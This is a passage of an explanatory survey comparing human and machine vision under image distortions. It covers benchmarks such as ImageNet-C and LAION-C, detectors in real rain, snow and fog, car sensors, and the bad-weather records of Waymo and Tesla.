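Changing the training method helped less. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, were about as robust as ordinary ones. The exception was SimCLR, which did better on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. SimCLR trains on photographs altered with random crops, colour changes and blur. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations were just as robust, so the alterations must have made the difference. They helped with noise even though noise was not one of them.

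Adversarial training exposes a network to tiny image changes calculated to mislead it. The more strongly a network had been trained this way, the worse it handled random damage to the image. Rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, made errors more like people's than most models did. To find out whether better labels were the reason, the researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than a standard one. Another ResNet-50, trained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions, did very badly on the distorted images, so neither the labels nor the method is enough on its own.

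In general, though, the models still made mistakes on different images than people did. On the 12 sets where models had overtaken people, the more robust models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five sets, error consistency (κ) with people rose almost in step with accuracy. Part of that rise may be purely mathematical, because the maximum possible κ increases as a weak model's accuracy approaches that of people.

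### Snow, fog and noise in web collections

A model trained on web images has probably seen snow, fog, blurred snapshots and grainy night photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark. They easily found images that resembled its noise, blur, weather and digital effects. ImageNet-C is therefore not out-of-distribution for models trained on LAION, as it was for networks trained on ImageNet, and a high score may show only that the model has seen similar images before.

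Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who wants a camera to recognise dogs in snow needn't mind if the model learned from photos of dogs in snow. People have seen snow too, so comparing them with a model in snow is arguably fairer if the model has also seen it. But the claim that human vision has a general way of coping is about disturbances a person has never seen, and ImageNet-C can no longer test whether web-trained models can cope with unfamiliar disturbances.

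Geirhos and colleagues had already raised the problem in a footnote. They thought CLIP's training data probably included few of their exact distortions, such as the eidolon images, but more greyscale and low-contrast images. If so, exposure during training can't easily explain why models overtook people on eidolons. That lead is not secure, because in the later Bern study the web-scale network SWAG did far worse than adults on the strongest eidolon distortion, though the conditions there favoured people.

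### Removing familiar images from the training set

The direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the familiar images and train the model again. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this with sketches. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images and left a collection no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

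Without the close matches, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. The close matches therefore accounted for about 5 percentage points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that something else in the web collection, perhaps its size and variety, explained most of the advantage.

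But deleting the images closest to a test sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of cats and chairs, from which a model can learn what sketches generally look like. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove all images in that style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train programs that separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 6.4% of the images left over from the 2023 experiment, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

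They then trained new versions of CLIP on 57 million images each. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Correct on photographs | Correct on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The loss was similar in proportion for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over. Their claim that web-scale training "merely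 creates the illusion" of generalisation is therefore too strong.

Both experiments concern artistic style, not noise or weather. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result in other domains, but the loss could well be smaller for snow. Training on artificial noise had helped a VGG-19 recognise vehicles in real bad weather, so a model trained without snowy images might still learn something useful from grainy photographs. To find out, researchers would have to remove every snowy image from a web collection and retrain. The program sorting the images would need a rule for whether a few flakes or a distant white mountain counts as snow.

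### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach, leaving the training data alone and inventing distortions that the web was unlikely to contain. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six, each at five strengths:

- mosaic, which replaces each small tile of the image with another photograph of similar average colour
- glitched, which shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colours out of line
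- vertical lines, which redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes
- luminance checkerboard, which changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 × 14 grid
- geometric shapes, which covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures
- stickers, which pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs

To check that these were unfamiliar, they calculated how far the images lie from LAION's in the features that a CLIP model computes. The measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the average and the spread of the features in two collections. For a single feature with average m and standard deviation s, it would be

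distance = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in one collection, and 8 with a standard deviation of 1 in the other, the distance is (8 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. The full measure does the same for all the features together and also accounts for how they vary with one another. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but doesn't prove it. Heavier damage would also move an image's features further from those of ordinary photographs, even if the type of damage were common. Li and colleagues also argue from the fact that models find LAION-C harder, but that could also be due to heavier damage, because the researchers adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. Photographic mosaics and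 deliberately glitched pictures are also art forms, so LAION probably contains a few, though they must be far rarer there than snow or blur.

### Results for people and models

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students. The students gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory and received a bonus for good results. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The categories differed somewhat from the earlier Tübingen ones and included snakes, fruit and musical instruments.

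The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The "best model" varies by row. The last column shows the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer, after extra training on the LAION-C distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best model | ViT-H after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
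| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 53.4% | 67.4% |

The average person easily beat the ResNet-50 on all six distortions, as in the older experiments. But one newer model, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six. It was the best model on mosaic, glitched and vertical lines, and only the best person beat it on mosaic and glitched. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers.

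On three of the distortions, the best person and the models scored too closely to tell which is better. Each student saw 600 images, apparently 300 for each of two distortions, so about six people attempted each distortion. With 300 answers, one person's score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. The human lead on mosaic and the model's lead on vertical lines are smaller than that, and they tied on the glitched images. On the other three distortions, the models led by 18 to 41 points, which is far too much to be chance.

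Two of those three distortions, the shapes and the stickers, cover the object. The shapes hide 62% of it at the lowest strength and 93% at the highest, and the stickers hide 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models often succeed by using whatever background remains visible. Blue water between the stickers, for example, may suggest a boat even if the boat is hidden. People could use the same clue, but they may be less used to identifying an object from scraps of its surroundings. A correct answer reached this way doesn't show that a model can recognise a hidden object, and the same method would probably fail for a boat on a trailer.

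Some models are also trained on a task that resembles these tests. EVA models learn partly by predicting the contents of hidden image patches, which Li and colleagues think may have prepared them for stickers and shapes. If so, the distortions were less new to EVA than to the students. But this training does not guarantee success with every kind of cover. BEiT-v2, which also learns from hidden patches, got 44% right with stickers, more than the best person, but only 12% with geometric shapes, where guessing gives about 6%. The exact scores for these two distortions are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by strength for ViT-H does not match its averages.

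The distorted images still contain a great deal of usable information that the original ViT-H did not use. After Li and colleagues trained it on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions added, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the greatest strength. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gap between performance with and without training on the distortions, which was large in the 2018 experiments, had become smaller but had not disappeared.

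### A disagreement with the online study

A year earlier, Shen and colleagues had found a larger gap between people and networks than previously known, and no network matched people throughout. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Li and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 2.5 seconds | 200 milliseconds, then a mask |
| People | 19 students in a laboratory | 7,718 people online |
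| Models | 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | roughly 20, from AlexNet to DINOv2 |
| Distortions | six rare, artificial ones | 14, mostly noise and blur, with frost |
| Human score for comparison | mainly the best person | the average person |
| Scoring | mainly average accuracy over five strengths | accuracy at every severity |

Neither viewing time nor the choice of participants can explain the disagreement between the studies. In LAION-C, where the models beat people, participants had more than ten times as long to look at each image, which should have helped them. They were also students in a quiet laboratory who could earn a bonus, and they ought to do better than strangers on their own screens. Both differences make the models' success in LAION-C more impressive.

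Part of this is due to scoring. A network gets full marks on Shen and colleagues' main index only if it matches people at every severity, but it can have a higher average than people without meeting that standard. On vertical lines, the best model had a higher average than people, but people beat every model at the greatest severity. By the stricter standard, people would keep some advantage on vertical lines, and probably on mosaic and glitched images too.

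The distortions probably matter more. LAION-C is very hard for people, who averaged 47% over its six distortions, compared with about 81% on frost in the online study. Many of its images show only scattered traces of the object, which models are good at using. In the online study, too, a few networks overtook people in the heaviest Gaussian noise. LAION-C has fewer of the milder images on which people stayed ahead.

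The models also differ, and the effect of that difference can't be separated from the other factors without a new experiment. The simplest would be to run EVA02-L and more recent models on the frost images, for which human answers already exist.

These results support a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues drew. The best models now match or exceed people's average accuracy on most of the artificial distortions in the Tübingen laboratory tests. The older claim that networks fail on any distortion outside their training is no longer true of these models. No comparable evidence shows that they match people in rain, falling snow or fog, though they probably cope fairly well with uniform fog because they succeed with low contrast.

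### Multimodal models in bad weather

Many people now use general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both text and images, instead of dedicated image classifiers. Li and colleagues tested two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same 16 categories to choose from. Averaged over all six distortions, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. The average person scored 47.0%, and taking the best person's score on each distortion gives an average of 55.2%. Both models did worse than the average person on mosaic. When GPT-4o made mistakes on stickers, it had usually named something shown in the stickers instead of the picture underneath.

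Newer models have long since replaced both, so these scores are weak evidence of what multimodal models can do in late 2026. Researchers have only recently begun to test such models in the style of ImageNet-C, according to *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026).

*ObsDriveBench* (2026) covers more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on driving scenes in rain, sleet, snow and fog. Most of the models did best in normal weather. Depending on the weather and sensor, GPT-5 scored between 35 and 54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 43 and 64. But the task was to judge how much a car's camera, radar or laser scanner could observe in the conditions, not to name an object. A model might recognise a lorry in the fog and still misjudge what the radar can detect. The low scores therefore show a weakness in reasoning about bad weather, but they don't establish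 whether the models also struggle to recognise objects in it.

The frost photographs from the online study would allow a direct comparison here too. Researchers would have to report whether the model could enlarge or filter the image before it answered, because a person who sees a photograph for 200 milliseconds can do neither.

### Different mistakes at similar accuracy

Li and colleagues also measured error consistency on LAION-C. Most values of κ between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, much as in 2021, so the gain in accuracy had not made the models' errors more like people's. There is no human benchmark for these values, because only one student saw each image, and so nobody can calculate how often two people would fail on the same one.

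Error consistency records whether an answer is wrong, but not what the wrong answer was. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked at the wrong answers themselves, using the human and network data from the 2018 Tübingen study. They asked whether confusions run more in one direction than the other. For two categories i and j, let C(i→j) be the share of pictures of i that an observer calls j. The imbalance is

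difference = |C(i→j) − C(j→i)|

If an observer labels 20% of cats "dog" but only 5% of dogs "cat", the imbalance for that pair is 0.15. Sixteen categories form 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues define breadth as the share of pairs with any imbalance, and strength as the average size of the imbalance in those pairs.

| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.54 | 0.141 |
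| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of distortions | 0.58 | 0.025 |

For many pairs of categories, people mistake one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. The networks have fewer of these imbalances, but theirs are much stronger because they give the same few answers for many different objects. This fits the older finding that networks answered "bottle" or "dog" to nearly everything under heavy noise, but the pattern also appears in milder failures. The answers that the networks overused also changed more from one distortion to the next than people's did.

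Training on distortions removed the strong imbalances but did not produce the human pattern. The imbalances of the networks in the last two rows are both few and weak. On a single overall measure of imbalance, these networks did not differ significantly from people, so such a measure can miss differences in the pattern.

Caglar and colleagues then examined 15 modern systems, including vision transformers and models trained on web-scale data. Every family of models had narrower and stronger imbalances than people, even CLIP and five other models that rank as the most human-like by error consistency. Those six averaged 0.50 for breadth, compared with 0.92 for people, in an analysis that combined the different strengths of each distortion.

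Breadth probably exaggerates the difference somewhat because it counts even the smallest imbalance. An accurate model makes few errors, so many pairs will have no imbalance. Strength is better evidence, at least for the older networks, because each person in the 2018 data had weaker imbalances than the ordinary networks did. All the comparisons with people use 16 categories, and Caglar and colleagues know of no matching human data for a larger set. With hundreds of possible answers, the errors of people and models might differ in other ways.

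## Car cameras and driverless cars in rain and snow

In most of the tests, people and networks had to name one object near the middle of a picture. In a driverless car's camera system, a program called an object detector must find every car, cyclist and pedestrian on or near the road, draw a box around each one and label it, without knowing in advance how many there are.

### Why finding objects is harder than naming them

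Many of the objects are tiny in the image. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 100 metres ahead, appears about 16 pixels tall and 5 wide. A few snowflakes or a little blur can obscure most of that.

The position has to be right too. Researchers compare the detector's box with one that a person has drawn:

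overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

A common rule counts a detection as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. For an object w pixels wide, a detector's box that is the right size but s pixels too far to one side has an overlap of (w − s)/(w + s). A 2-pixel error on the distant pedestrian gives 3/7, or 0.43, which counts as a miss. At 10 metres the same pedestrian is 48 pixels wide, and the same error gives 0.92.

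A detector also attaches a confidence to each box, and the car ignores boxes below some threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real objects but also produces more false alarms. The usual score, average precision (AP), summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and 100 is perfect. An AP of 36 does not mean the detector finds 36% of the objects. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path lowers AP no more than missing one on the far pavement, and AP does not show whether a false alarm would make the car brake suddenly in traffic.

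### Detectors on corrupted photographs in 2019

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to three collections of photographs with labelled boxes around objects. Cityscapes shows street scenes, while PASCAL VOC and COCO show many kinds of everyday objects. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time. For the last column, the training set also included a copy of every photograph repainted in the style of an artwork.

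| Collection | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept | Corrupted, with repainted copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% | 56.2 |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% | 17.2 |

Michaelis and colleagues attribute the detector's heavy loss on Cityscapes to the dataset's many small objects. The detector lost far more there than on COCO, which uses the same measure. The PASCAL VOC scores are not quite comparable with these, because they count any overlap above 0.5 as a match, while COCO and Cityscapes scores also average over much stricter thresholds.

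Adding the repainted copies raised the Cityscapes score on corrupted images by 41% and lowered the score on clean ones by only 0.1 points. A detector trained only on repainted photographs scored 8 points lower on clean images, so here too training on both kinds of picture worked better than training on either alone.

Detectors with a more powerful image-processing network mostly gained the same number of points on corrupted photographs as on clean ones. ResNet-50 had improved on AlexNet in much the same way in simulated snow.

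The researchers then tried a more realistic fog, which obscures distant objects more than near ones. The densest version has a β of 0.02 per metre, almost the same as in the worked example, where visibility is 200 metres at the 2% threshold.

| Fog, β per metre | Ordinary training | With repainted copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 |

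Repainted photographs helped this detector a great deal in the street fog, although they had hardly helped a network name objects in ImageNet-C's fog. This may be because ImageNet-C's fog adds a patchy cloud pattern that the street fog lacks.

On photographs of real weather from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, a detector trained only in clear weather scored almost as well in rain (27.6) as in clear weather (27.8), but dropped to 23.6 in snow. The test may understate the effect of rain, since many of the photographs labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, as Michaelis and colleagues note. Darkness had a larger effect, lowering the score of a detector trained by day from 30.0 to 21.5.

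### Photographs taken in real rain, snow and fog

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, and kept only stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to pair each picture with a clear view of the same place. The collection has 4,006 labelled photographs, about 1,000 for each condition.

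The task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or truck. The score is the same overlap measure as before, but calculated from each class's pixels instead of from boxes, then averaged over the classes. The table shows results for HRNet, a strong network of the time, which scored 80.4 on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes.

| HRNet's training photographs | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
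|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear weather) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| ACDC (all four conditions) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Training on only 1,600 photographs of bad weather recovered most of the loss. A version trained on both collections scored 74.8 on ACDC and 81.2 on Cityscapes, so training on bad weather did not harm its performance in good weather.

But the two collections also differ in their cameras and streets, and a network trained on ACDC adapts to those as well as to the weather. In another experiment, which helps separate these effects, Sakaridis and colleagues trained copies of a network called DeepLabv3+ on one condition each and tested them on the others.

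| Training photographs | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (Cityscapes) | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Night | 58.5 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| Snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The night photographs contain no fog, rain or snow, so the gain from training on them gives a rough idea of how much the camera and the streets matter. In snow, training on night photographs added about 8 points, training on rain added 21, and training on snow itself added 28. Much of what a network learns from one kind of real weather therefore seems to carry over to another. The Tübingen networks trained on artificial noise showed no such carry-over. But rain, snow and fog share a grey sky, flat light and often a wet road, which a network can learn from any of the three.

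The network was worst at telling road from pavement in snow, which covers both. It was worst at identifying people in fog, where it scored 53.5, compared with 78.2 in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest this is because fog takes away the contrast of distant people, who are already small in the image.

ACDC allows a closer comparison with human vision in real weather than most collections do. On a first pass, its labellers marked only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather picture, and on a second they used the clear view and the original video to fill in the rest. One experiment gave the network full credit for the areas that people had been unable to label on the first pass. This raised DeepLabv3+'s score by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but by only 1.5 in rain and in snow, to 75.0 and 72.0. Nearly all of the network's remaining errors in rain and snow were therefore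 in areas that people could identify.

This supports the claim that rain and snow do little harm to human recognition. But each picture took an average of 3.3 hours to label, while a driver gets a brief look at a moving scene. The human labels were also used as the correct answers.

### Recent detectors on the same roads

Five years later, detectors trained only on good weather still do much worse in bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. The least robust detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average over the four conditions.

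Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the weather and the darkness, which is too strong, because the camera and the streets also changed. Their finding that the losses were largest for buses is also weakly supported, because the fog photographs contained just 23 buses.

Large pretrained models have improved results on ACDC without labelled pictures of bad weather. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods that adapt a network from Cityscapes to ACDC using unlabelled photographs. The best scored 45.7 overall, while the same type of network scored 47.1 after training on 100 labelled photographs. *ICM* (2026) reports that an adaptation method performed much better with DINOv3, a model pretrained on a very large set of images, and adds a technique that beats earlier results by a further 1.9 points.

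Detectors have benefited too. In *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a detector that learned from a large pretrained model scored 9.5 points higher on ACDC's rain images than an earlier method. The gains in rain and snow were larger than at night. However, the rain score averages eight classes, and about 6.5 of the 9.5 points came from two of them, riders (up 28.4 points) and trucks (up 23.8). Rare classes have few examples in each kind of weather, so a handful of trucks can change the average substantially.

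Another approach keeps the same detector but changes how the car uses it. If fog lowers the detector's confidence in real objects, a threshold that works on a clear day will discard too many of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each type of weather can recover the missed objects, and how many more false alarms this causes. The paper also notes that collections of real bad-weather images are small. One well-known set of foggy driving scenes has 101 images.

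### How simulated weather can mislead

Real photographs of bad weather are scarce, so researchers often add rain or snow to clear ones. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that such tests confuse the cause of the damage with its appearance. Blur, for example, can come from a lens that is out of focus, from movement during the exposure or from software that smooths the picture. These look alike but behave differently. When a car drives past objects, movement blurs the near ones more than the distant ones, whereas smoothing usually affects the whole picture equally. A detector that copes with one kind of blur may therefore fail on another.

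Simulated snow likewise imitates the flakes in the air but not the white roads and hidden lane markings that come with them.

The same setting can also differ in strength between programs. Becker and colleagues show that two widely used programs, which both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels from 1 to 5, produce different amounts of blur at the same level. They propose measuring how far each damaged picture differs from the original in pixel values, structure and the features a neural network extracts. They intend these measurements to describe the damage, not to predict how badly a detector will do.

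That caution is justified, because Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to do slightly better on corruptions that changed the pixel values more (r = 0.45). Fog changes every pixel but leaves local outlines in place, while impulse noise greatly harms detection even though it changes few pixels.

Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tied their simulation more closely to real weather. Their benchmark tests programs that count people in crowds, but the method would also suit detectors for cars. They measured the contrast and colour saturation of real rainy photographs, and the brightness and saturation of real snowy ones, then kept their artificial rain and snow within those ranges. They also checked samples to make sure the labelled heads were still visible, which would address one of the complaints about ImageNet-C's highest severity.

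This rules out snow of an impossible brightness, but a picture can have realistic brightness and saturation and still show flakes of the wrong size, or flakes falling in front of a sunlit street. A stricter test would compare how detectors perform in simulated and real weather at the same places, and ACDC's paired photographs would allow it.

### Removing the rain before detection

A program could also clean the picture before passing it to an ordinary detector, which learned from clear pictures and would then get something like them. Michaelis and colleagues cite work on traffic cameras in which removing the rain raised recognition rates. They also note the main drawback, that each such program handles only one type of damage. A program that removes rain streaks, for example, may do nothing for fog.

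A picture that looks better to people may not be better for a detector. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared cleaning the picture with training on real and on simulated bad weather, and found that cleaning did not necessarily give the best detection.

One reason to expect this is that the cleaning program has only the damaged picture of the scene, so it must use other pictures to guess what a streak or flake has hidden. The guess may look convincing and still be wrong. The program may also mistake a real detail for rain. A distant pedestrian 5 pixels wide and 16 tall is a thin upright mark, much like a streak, so the program may remove the pedestrian along with the rain. A detector trained on rainy pictures can learn for itself what to ignore.

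### What cameras, lidar and radar each lose

A car doesn't have to rely on cameras alone. Many driverless cars also carry lidar and radar, which fail in different ways.

A camera depends on light from the scene, so its images have the same problems as any photograph, including low contrast in fog and drops on the glass in front of it. But it is the only one of the three sensors that can detect the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

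Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser light takes to return, which is 333 nanoseconds for a car 50 metres ahead and 33 for a snowflake 5 metres ahead. It records the snowflake as a point in space, so heavy snow produces a cloud of these points around the sensor. Software can delete many of them because they are isolated and vanish by the next scan. The flakes also block some of the laser light, which weakens the signal from distant objects, and software cannot restore what was lost.

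Lidar light also has to cross fog twice. With a visibility of 200 metres at the 5% threshold, a camera sees an object 100 metres away at 22% of its contrast. If the fog scatters the laser as strongly as it does daylight, only

exp(−2 × 0.015 × 100) ≈ 5%

of the light survives the trip there and back. Lidar does not need daylight, but in fog it is no substitute for a clear view.

Most car radars use radio waves with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unhindered. Large raindrops are as big as the wavelength and weaken the signal somewhat. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching, but its resolution is coarse. The smallest angle it can separate, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.004/0.1, or 0.04,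 which is 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At that range, the radar may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked van beside them.

Combining sensors can make up for some of these losses. If radar detects something 40 metres ahead in fog and lidar shows that it is about as tall as a person, the car can brake before its cameras have recognised anything. A human driver must see the object first. A driverless car can therefore be safe in fog even if its cameras are much worse than human eyes.

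The benefit of combining sensors depends on their failing at different times. If the cameras miss 10% of objects and the radar misses 20%, both will miss only 2% if their failures are independent. Wet snow that sticks to the front of the car can block several sensors at once, and then the share of objects missed by both is much higher. The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for every sensor's false alarms.

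The two best-known American driverless-car companies use different sensors. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla's reliance on cameras alone as a bet on lower costs, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, combines cameras, radar and lidar.

### Waymo in snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claimed that the company's system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures", and said that it was still working towards handling snowier winter weather. Waymo's newer hardware has 17-megapixel cameras and a lidar with longer range. A Waymo vice-president said this hardware would let the cars see the road in rain, snow and ice, according to *Waymo第6代Driver系統 可應付惡劣天候*, a report in the US Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網.

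Waymo tested its cars in several snowy cities in the winter of 2025–26. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the cars in Philadelphia drove themselves with a human driver on board. Waymo said they could already steer around snowbanks, but it was still working out where to let passengers in and out when snow was piled at the kerb. In April, the company tested its newest system in the snow of the Sierra Nevada, also with a safety driver (KUNR, *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026).

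The public evidence on safety in snow is thin. AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. By then, the company had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, mostly in warm cities, so its snow mileage was equal to less than 0.05% of that total.

Driving 100,000 miles in snow without an injury crash is weak evidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. If human drivers had a hypothetical rate of one injury crash per million miles in snow, a car with the same rate would complete 100,000 miles without one about 90% of the time. Many considerably worse cars would usually do so too. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people, a car would need to drive about 3 million miles in snow without an injury crash.

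Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions (L.A. Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). It also plans to operate in Toronto. Experts there think the difficulties with snow can be overcome, but that this will take more time and training data (Hughes, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, 2026).

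### Waymo in heavy rain

Waymo carries passengers in ordinary rain, but its cars have repeatedly had trouble with flooded roads. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into floodwater in Texas. The recall changed their software and tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company later stopped service in Atlanta because a car had again driven into a flooded street.

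On 18 November 2026, a storm brought 58.7 millimetres of rain to the centre of San Francisco, almost as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had reduced its robotaxi fleet in advance and suspended service shortly after 11 in the morning. By then some cars had stopped in flooded streets and were blocking traffic. The mayor counted at least five, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Service resumed the next day, but Waymo paused it again on 23 November before the next storms arrived.

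That same month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incidents with emergency vehicles and construction sites, not because of the weather.

These failures come from the difficulty of judging how deep water is, and have little to do with recognising objects through rain. A camera may have a perfect view of a flooded street, but the surface doesn't show the depth, and lidar and ordinary car radar can't measure it reliably either. Human drivers have the same difficulty, but they may remember that the road dips there or watch how other cars get through. Waymo's main protection is to stop driving when the forecast is bad. This may well be safe, but it means the company's record in rain leaves out many of the worst days, when some people still drive.

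### The inquiry into Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes by itself but requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua news agency report reprinted by 新浪汽车.

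In March 2026 the regulator widened the inquiry to 3.2 million cars and moved it to the engineering analysis stage. *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* reports that the regulator was concerned the system might fail to detect problems or warn the driver in poor visibility. The inquiry now covers nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone. A separate investigation covers Teslas that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights.

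The nine crashes happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by the American site Electrek. These conditions all reduce contrast in a camera image, though none of them is rain or snow. In July, NHTSA demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Tesla had removed the forward radar from its most popular models in 2021, and the regulator suspects the document shows that the company knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA also asked about Tesla's advertising, including a claim that FSD can drive in a snowstorm.

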